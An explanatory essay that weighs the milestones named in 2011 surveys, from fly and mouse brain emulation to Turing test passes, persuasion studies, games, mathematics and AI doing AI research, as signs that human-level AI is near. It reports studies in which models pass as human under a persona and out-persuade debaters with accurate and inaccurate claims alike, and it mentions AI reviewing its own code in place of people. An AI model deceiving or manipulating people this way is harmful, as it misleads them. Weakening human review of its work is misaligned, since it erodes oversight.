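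The hardest problem is working out what each neuron does. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Modellers would instead have to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and chemistry. The researchers plan to learn how to do this in worms, flies and young fish, where they can measure almost everything, and then apply the method to mammals.

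A faithful mouse emulation would therefore be important because it would show that someone had solved this problem in a mammal. Researchers could do much of the remaining work with more money and faster computers, though perhaps not within five years. A faithful macaque emulation would be a much more reliable milestone, since researchers would already have scanned and modelled a brain with a thirteenth as many neurons as ours. They would still have to check that the human emulation was faithful, which would be hard because doctors can record only from small areas of a patient's brain.

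### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

Work on small animals suggests that scale isn't the only difficulty. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons. Models of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviours, but no model that Zanichelli and colleagues rated, of any species, scored highly on every aspect of an emulation.

Among animals with complex brains, the fruit fly is the most advanced case. In October 2024 the international FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a second map, published in September 2026, of more than 166,000 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

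Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working model of the whole female fly brain alongside the FlyWire map. They gave every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant for the entire brain (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. When they tested the model's predictions in living flies, some held and some failed, according to the Russian newspaper article *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026). Partial success is remarkable for a model this crude, and it shows that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function.

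In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the claim, but probably far fewer read the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which makes much more modest claims.

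Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model and converts the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the body. They describe the visual system activity shown prominently in the video as "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

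Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a script with three rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network between them until the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as conceding that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon's engineers set theirs by hand, but in both cases lifelike movement is very weak evidence that the brain model is correct.

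One Oxford respondent in 2011 would have counted a monkey emulation only if it performed like a monkey. That condition is sensible but not sufficient, because someone would also have to check that the activity inside the copy matched a real monkey's, including in situations the modellers hadn't prepared for. Andregg defended his wording by saying that uploading comes in levels. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with brain emulation, responded to the dispute by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. Without them, the first "emulated mouse" will probably start the same argument.

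Someone could make that argument soon. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which is very ambitious because nobody has mapped a mouse's brain. Another start-up, Exin, has already announced a "digital twin" of a mouse. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reports that an AI agent spent three nights showing one mouse images and sounds, predicting its reactions and correcting the model. Exin's work has not been peer reviewed. However accurate it becomes, a model fitted to a mouse's reactions is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

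### Turing's child

The three Oxford respondents who chose a child-level machine were using an idea that Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind, so he suggested a faster way, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contains little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the program might be fairly easy to write. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

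Turing's child machine is one that learns. If a machine learns as a toddler does, it should reach adult ability once it has had enough experience. "Toddler-level" could also mean that a machine only matches a toddler's current abilities. That would be a poor milestone, because a system could have a two-year-old's vocabulary and grip and never improve.

Whether a child-level machine would reach adult level within five years depends on how fast it learns. A two-year-old needs about 16 years to grow up, so a machine at that level would have to learn more than three times as fast as a human. A machine at the level of a seven- or eight-year-old, which another respondent named, would have to learn about twice as fast. A computer could easily read at either speed, and many copies could share what they learned. Learning to handle objects or get along with people may be harder to speed up, because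 objects fall and people talk at their usual pace.

### Machines that skipped the nursery

The animal and child answers both assume that AI will develop in roughly the order that minds do in nature, from animal to child to adult. A respondent who expected HLMI within five years of a rat-level machine presumably didn't expect AI to do expert mathematics before it could navigate as well as a rat.

In practice, progress has been far less orderly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and movement remained extremely difficult. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are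 very sophisticated even though they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and seems hard to us mainly because we aren't very good at it.

AI systems now do expert-level mathematics, yet household robots are much less dependable than a seven-year-old at clearing the table in an unfamiliar house. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that no AI system understands the physical world as well as a cat, which has no language but can plan a jump onto a shelf it has never seen. He also calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 received as text, and he concludes that a machine can't reach human level by learning from text alone.

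The data comparison is a weaker argument than the cat example, because much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive and children who are blind from birth still grow up to reason as well as anyone else. The cat example does show that a system can be excellent at things humans find hard and poor at things animals find easy. If HLMI can arrive while still poor at those things, it could come before the animal milestones are reached, and they would give no warning. The Oxford definition leaves open whether this can happen, because it includes common sense, some of which is about how objects behave.

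If LeCun is right that this physical understanding is indispensable, a cat-level or toddler-level machine could be a better trigger today than it was in 2011. Back then, its makers would still have had to add language, mathematics and most of what adults know. Existing systems now have much of that, so a toddler's grasp of the world might be one of the last things missing. To reach HLMI, though, the two sets of abilities would have to work together, and nobody knows how hard it would be to combine them.

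Emulation avoids most of this problem. A mouse emulation would have all of a mouse's abilities, because its makers would have copied the whole brain. Researchers would also naturally start with small brains and work up to large ones. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, describes faithful emulation of small brains as "the necessary first step" towards larger ones. So it is still reasonable to expect animals to come first in emulation, even though that belief has been a very poor guide to other kinds of AI.

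Even so, the steps from one animal to the next are not equally hard. Mineault notes that brains differ little from fly to fly and that wiring drives a fly's behavior, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A perfect emulation of a fly brain would therefore be weaker evidence about mammals than a perfect emulation of a mouse brain would be about humans.

Human brain emulation also looks distant. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it "likely a few decades away", and the Asimov Press essayist agrees. The essayist took up the subject hoping that emulations would make advanced AI safer, but is now less certain that they will because AI is developing so fast.

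## Which of the named tests have been passed, and did human-level AI follow?

Nobody has emulated a mouse, so the five years after that milestone haven't begun. But machines have passed several of the tests of ability that people named in 2011 and 2012, and for at least one of them the five years are already over.

The argument for using a test as a trigger usually depends on the idea that some problems are AI-complete, meaning that a system could solve them only if it could also solve every other problem humans can solve. The term imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain large family of problems and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving all the others. Theorists prove this by showing how to translate any problem in the family into that problem.

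There is no such proof for AI-completeness, but there is an informal version of the argument for the Turing test. A judge can test almost any mental task, such as adding, playing chess or explaining a joke, by typing a question. To fool a judge who asked hard questions for as long as they liked, a machine would have to match a person at nearly everything that can be done in text. The argument fails if the judge asks easy questions or has only a few minutes.

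Chess never had even an informal argument of this kind, since other problems, such as legal disputes, can't be translated into chess positions. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who give a different reason for the early interest in chess. The first AI scientists believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

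It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from chess masters. It could only play chess. Go then looked like a better test, because it has far too many possible moves for that kind of search and strong players say they rely on intuition. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It had learned which moves looked promising from human games and from playing itself, and it searched only those. The learning methods behind AlphaGo have proved useful elsewhere, but the program could only play Go.

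HLMI had not arrived by May 2002, five years after Kasparov's defeat, or by March 2021, five years after Lee's. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it, to preserve something distinctively human. He is probably partly right, but people also had a good reason to change their minds about chess, because Deep Blue didn't show them how thinking works in general, as they had expected a champion program to do.

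### The Turing test

The first widely reported pass was a mistake. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of bad answers. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that the organisers had misread Turing. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and the organisers treated this forecast as the pass mark. Anyone who believed the announcement and thought HLMI would follow within five years of a Turing test pass should have expected it by June 2019.

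*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) provided much better evidence from two controlled experiments. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Someone guessing at random would pick the machine as the person half the time, so a machine passes if judges pick it about half the time or more.

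*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, covers 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with and without instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise a weak opponent.

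| System | Persona instructions | Share of games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 more games with new participants and 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5 still passed, though its score was lower than GPT-4.5's, which could be due to the extra time or the change of model.

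Temtsin and colleagues dispute that any machine has passed Turing's test, arguing that he set a different standard. In his original game, a man pretends to be a woman, and Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man. They ran both games 37 times each, with the players in separate rooms and no time limit. Judges correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of the 37 games, no better than chance, and identified the machine in 36 of 37.

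This is a fair objection to how other researchers have scored the test, but weak evidence about the models Jones and Bergen tested. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and told it to answer formally, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen found that such instructions matter a great deal, and GPT-4o failed in their study too when it had no persona. The missing time limit doesn't clearly explain the difference either, because Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between game length and the judge's accuracy.

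Machines seem to have passed a short Turing test with ordinary judges in March 2025, so the five years run until March 2030. The pass came early compared with two past forecasts. In a poll at the AGI-09 conference, cited in the Oxford survey's report, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of a pass by 2040. Loveland had allowed about 20 years from 2012 for the test in its simplest form. Nobody knows how the same models would do against expert judges who had several hours and a cash prize to win, which is closer to the "well constructed" test that Finin wanted.

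Still, the transcripts suggest that the short test has little to do with AI-completeness. A judge could use it to probe almost any ability, but Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk, such as asking about the other person's day, in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who said they thought a witness was human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

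The Oxford respondent who wanted evidence of logical and creative thinking, as well as passing the test, foresaw part of this problem. Today's models can produce plenty of evidence of both, but the respondent didn't say how good either had to be.

### Winning an argument

IBM built Project Debater for almost exactly the kind of debate that one Oxford respondent had named. In February 2019, it debated pre-school subsidies with Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and after 25 minutes the audience chose Natarajan as the winner (Fortune, 2019).

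Language models have since become far more persuasive than most people. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a debater or an AI for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again.

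To give the debaters an advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues let them choose the topics, gave them three weeks' notice, paid each of them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by 12.9. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

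Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changing people's minds.

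Tying with some of the world's best debaters is still a remarkable result for an AI that wasn't allowed to use its speed. But it doesn't count as winning a debate, because each participant heard from only one side, so neither the debater nor the AI had to answer a rebuttal or keep an audience's attention. If the respondent would have accepted this as close enough, the five years run until June 2031.

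### Reading and quiz shows

Levesque's milestone, reading as well as a 10-year-old, is harder to date because he didn't say how to test it. At about the same time, he proposed a related test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. A child finds this easy, and Levesque hoped that a machine would need some common sense to get such questions right.

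By 2019, several language models were answering more than 90% of these questions correctly. Two of the people who had designed the challenge with Levesque later co-wrote a review of it with the word "defeat" in the title. But no one thought that the models of 2019 could otherwise read like a 10-year-old. They often lost track of a story after a few paragraphs.

The argument became much harder to reject in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A 10-year-old couldn't follow most of the questions. Someone could reply that a child reading a novel keeps track of what the characters want over hundreds of pages, and that GPT-4 couldn't take in that much text at once. The five years end in March 2028 if the test was passed in March 2023, but they ended in 2024 if it was passed in 2019.

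Loveland suggested a "pure" learning program that wins at *Jeopardy!*. The median Oxford respondent had given Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, but its win presumably didn't satisfy Loveland. Modern language models learn from text and are very good at trivia, so they probably meet the spirit of his condition. Without a proper match against champions, it is similarly hard to say when they first did so.

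### Learning many games

The LessWrong user who asked for a program that could beat a chess master without having been designed for chess got one fairly quickly. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It beat a leading chess program that was already much stronger than any human. DeepMind had built in the rules and trained a separate copy for each game, so a strict judge might say AlphaZero was still designed for board games. But it meets the request as worded, and HLMI had not arrived by December 2022, when the five years ended.

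Legg's test was more demanding, requiring a system to learn a very wide range of games through something like sight and to transfer what it learned between them. In February 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. It reached at least three-quarters of a professional games tester's score on more than half of them. However, it trained a new network for each game, so it transferred nothing between them.

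Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, was a single network that could play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It had learned about 600 tasks, mostly by imitating other programs that could already do them. Gato is the best match for the "impressive proto-AGI" that Legg had expected by the end of 2019, although it arrived over two years late. Its experience of old tasks helped it learn some new ones but made little difference to others, so it only partly meets his condition about transfer. If Gato is generously counted as Legg's milestone, the five years after it end in May 2027.

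In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of the same ability. It consists of small games on coloured grids, and players have to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games, while the best AI system at launch scored less than 1%.

Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9% with a harness that has features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison and says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

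Astra had to learn each game's rules by playing, which is close to what Legg described. But grid puzzles are a narrow selection of games, and they involve much less perception than video games. If his milestone was reached in September 2026, the five years end in September 2031.

### Mathematicians as good as the best

AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest group, Tier 4, is at the level of research mathematics. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of that group. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems this September. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the group saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish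 strong systems from one another.

These problems have definite answers that Epoch already knew, whereas the best human mathematicians prove new results and decide what is worth proving. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI offered some evidence on whether AI can prove new results. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with 722 manuscripts written by a model OpenAI hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI concedes that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

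A Lean proof leaves very little room for mistakes in the reasoning, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Mathematicians will have to judge how important the results are, and they have had almost no time to read them. If they eventually agree that the model belongs with the best mathematicians, the five-year period will end in about October 2031.

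### Which windows have closed?

Whether HLMI has followed any of these milestones depends on whether it has already arrived, and some people think it has. In the Scientific American article, a friend of the writer says that AI already has humanlike intelligence, and that most people in 1995 would have agreed if they had seen today's systems. The 2011 definition is more demanding, and no developer has shown a system that could take over the mental work of a head teacher, an auditor and a film producer without people doing the parts it can't.

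Here is where each test stands by that definition. Nobody in the two surveys named the first two, but people once had similar hopes for them.

| Test | Best candidate for a pass | Five years end | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | May 2002 | Window closed without HLMI |
| Beating a top Go player | AlphaGo, March 2016 | March 2021 | Window closed without HLMI |
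| Beating a chess master without being designed for chess | AlphaZero, December 2017 | December 2022 | Window closed without HLMI |
| Learning many games, with transfer | Gato, May 2022, or GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | May 2027 or September 2031 | Window open, if either counts |
| Reading like a 10-year-old | GPT-4, March 2023 | March 2028 | Window open, but closed in 2024 if the 2019 results count |
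| Turing test, short and with ordinary judges | GPT-4.5, March 2025 | March 2030 | Window open |
| Turing test, long and with expert judges | None | Not started | Cannot be judged |
| Winning an Oxford Union-style debate | Several language models, June 2026, in written conversations | June 2031 | Cannot be judged |
| Mathematicians as good as the best humans | An unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | October 2031 | Cannot be judged yet |
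| A "pure" learning program winning at *Jeopardy!* | Language models, date unclear | Unclear | Cannot be judged |
| Robots beating professional footballers | None | Not started | Not reached |

### Why a machine can pass without general ability

Someone who can out-argue a world champion can also remember last week's meeting, learn a new job and notice when a plan no longer makes sense, because the same brain does all of it. A machine may be built or trained in a way that gives it the tested ability but few of the others.

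In several of the results above, a small change unrelated to general ability made a large difference to the score. GPT-4.5 went from failing the Turing test to beating real people at it when a description of a shy young person who uses slang was added to its prompt. Bergen commented that such models can appear human but may not be able to work out for themselves what that would take. In the persuasion study, the machine's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to type at human speed.

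The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are a less clear example. Astra scored 37 percentage points higher with different software around the same model, so it is hard to say how much of the ability belongs to the model. But HLMI can include such software as well as a model. If the same kind of software would help Astra as much with ordinary work as it does with puzzles, the higher score is more relevant.

Most of the tests are also short. The longest conversations in the Turing test study lasted 15 minutes, and the median conversation in the persuasion study was about as long. Substituting for a person usually means keeping a project on course for months and learning from mistakes. Even the mathematics problems, which can take an expert days or weeks, are fully specified and have a clear way to check the answer.

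### The case for waiting

Someone who named one of these tests in 2011 could reply that it is too early to say the prediction failed. Every five-year period in the table that began when a language model passed a test is still running, except perhaps the one for reading, which might have ended in 2024. The periods that have clearly ended began when Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaZero passed tests, and those systems could only play board games.

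The machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 couldn't hold a conversation. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, learned unfamiliar games and solved research-level mathematics problems in 2026, two abilities that different people had named fifteen years earlier as signs that HLMI was close. Anyone who believed that general ability would show up as success on many unrelated tests has better evidence now than ever before. The false alarms from board games are weak evidence against this argument, because those programs never had the breadth it relies on.

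Nearly all of the recent passes, though, came from the same technology, a large network trained on huge amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. That technology may have a weakness that keeps it from replacing people at most work. Such a weakness would be consistent with every one of these results, so six passes are not much stronger evidence that human-level AI will follow than two or three would be.

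A prediction of this kind can also come true without the milestone being informative. If HLMI arrives in 2029, the claim that it would follow the Turing test within five years will be correct. But Legg already gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2028 when he answered Kruel's questions, before he had seen a machine pass any test. The result of March 2025 should have changed the forecast of someone with his views very little, particularly as it depended on a paragraph of instructions about slang. If HLMI does turn out to have been less than five years away, the same result would have been far more useful to the median Oxford respondent, who expected to wait until 2050.

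## Is an AI that can do AI research a better trigger?

One Oxford respondent in 2011 named "an AI that is a human level AI researcher" as the milestone. AI research, unlike chess or conversation, is the work that leads to HLMI, so reaching this milestone would cause further progress as well as being a sign of it.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process.

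Good's machine surpasses people at everything, so in his argument HLMI comes before the explosion. The Oxford respondent started from a weaker machine, one that only matches people at a single job. A company with hundreds of researchers would gain little from one such machine, but it could make copies. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI. A company with an AI at their level could run thousands or even millions of copies, day and night. The article also cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast.

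### Twenty years of research in five

Suppose that people working at today's pace would need another 20 years to build HLMI. To finish in five, research has to go four times as fast. Now suppose that 30% of the work can't go any faster, because it consists of waiting for computing power or for experiments to finish. That part alone takes six years, even if AI does everything else overnight. In general:

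years needed = years left × (stuck share + (1 − stuck share) ÷ speed-up)

"Years left" means years at today's pace, and the "stuck share" is the part of the work that can't be accelerated. The table shows how much faster the rest of the work must go for HLMI to arrive within five years.

| Years left at today's pace | Nothing stuck | 10% stuck | 20% stuck | 30% stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 times | 2.3 times | 2.7 times | 3.5 times |
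| 20 | 4 times | 6 times | 16 times | Impossible (at least 6 years) |
| 40 | 8 times | 36 times | Impossible (at least 8 years) | Impossible (at least 12 years) |

Someone who thinks ten years of work remain can expect HLMI within the five-year window despite quite severe bottlenecks, while someone who thinks 40 years remain would have to believe that almost everything can speed up. They could agree on exactly what an AI that does AI research would be able to do and still disagree about whether it is a trigger.

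Nobody knows the stuck share either. Speeding up one part of a process makes the slower parts matter more, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code too, if it trusted the reviews. A shortage of chips is harder to get around. J. Storrs Hall, another expert Kruel interviewed, thought that most experimentation and data gathering was "resource-limited rather than smarts-limited".

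Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a reason to think the stuck share would shrink. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could finish them faster on the same hardware. If AI halved the time that experiments and training runs take, the stuck part of a 20-year project would fall from six years to three. Speeding up the other 14 years of work sevenfold would then bring the total to five years.

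The speed-up probably won't stay constant, which matters at least as much. If research runs at twice today's pace in the first year and the pace doubles every year after that, 20 years of work takes about 3.4 years. If it starts at four times today's pace but drops to twice in the second year and then back to normal, the same work takes 16 years. Because the second case starts faster, observers would probably mistake it for the milestone during the first year.

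### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to model the whole sequence from an automated coder, which can do all the programming at a leading AI company, to superintelligence. A superhuman AI researcher can take over AI research completely, and a superintelligent AI researcher is far better at it than any person. The model also includes an AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to HLMI but stricter, since the 2011 definition doesn't require HLMI to match top experts.

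The intervals were extremely short in *AI 2027*, the scenario the project published in April 2025. In it, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027 and makes AI research five times as fast as it would be with people alone. A superhuman researcher follows in August, with a multiplier of 25, and a superintelligent one in November, with a multiplier of 250. Superintelligence arrives in December, nine months after the coder, so even the coder would fall well within the five-year limit for a trigger.

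The multipliers are meant to describe overall progress, after allowing for limited computing power. By the formula above, research can go 25 times as fast only if less than 4% of it is stuck at the old pace, and 250 times as fast only if less than 0.4% is. That makes the later intervals much more speculative than the first. But the five-year claim doesn't require such large speedups. Even if the intervals were five times as long as in the scenario, superintelligence would follow the coder in less than four years.

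The project has since moved its dates in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the automated coder later than the scenario had. The forecasters moved their dates earlier in April 2026, as the length of the tasks that AI could complete kept growing quickly, and did so again in November 2026. In the post *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the direction of the latest change reasonable. The project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat under 50%.

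All these updates are mainly about when the sequence begins. An earlier coder doesn't by itself shorten the wait between the coder and HLMI, and could lengthen it if the coder arrives before the computing power it needs for its experiments.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Whether the pace keeps rising or fades depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong this feedback must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires:

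return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the return to research from past growth. In recent years, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a third of the computing power it took the year before. Research effort, mostly staff and chips for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives a return of 1.

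The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself if those 0.6 points make AI research about 10% more productive, so that the next improvement is at least as large in proportion. This requires a productivity gain of roughly 15% per point.

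They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

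Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain is between 1.4 and 2 times, the range technical workers reported in another survey, the gain per point is only 2% to 4%. The feedback would then have to be roughly four to seven times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly estimated that the feedback was 5 to 10 times too weak.

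But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points added nothing, because early coding agents were too unreliable to save anyone time, and the last six produced the whole fourfold gain. The recent rate would then be about 26% a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, citing OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

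So the economists' conclusion that the feedback isn't yet strong enough is a reasonable reading of very little data. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In a METR note (2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall. If training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, it can cut the total by at most half. Some parts of the process also have a natural limit. For example, if software already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, better software can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part of the work that AI can't yet improve.

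The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from those still needed for HLMI. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a training program run faster. AI could keep speeding up its own progress on such tasks for years while remaining poor at managing people or judging a film script. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than general acceleration, but they accept that a narrow system might discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

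Self-sustaining acceleration is a poor test of the trigger, though. If ten years of work remain at today's pace and nothing holds it up, research at a steady twice that pace would produce HLMI in five years without an explosion. A loop can also cross the threshold into self-sustaining acceleration while progress is still slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and finds that this change need not come at any particular level of ability, that it can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast without it. We may therefore learn little about which side of the threshold we are on from a named ability such as "human-level AI researcher".

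### Has anyone built one?

No company says it has an AI that can replace its researchers. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Someone who accepted the intern as a trigger would expect HLMI by September 2031, and someone who waited for the researcher would expect it by March 2033 if OpenAI meets its target.

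In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Some of the agents' work may be duplicated or useless.

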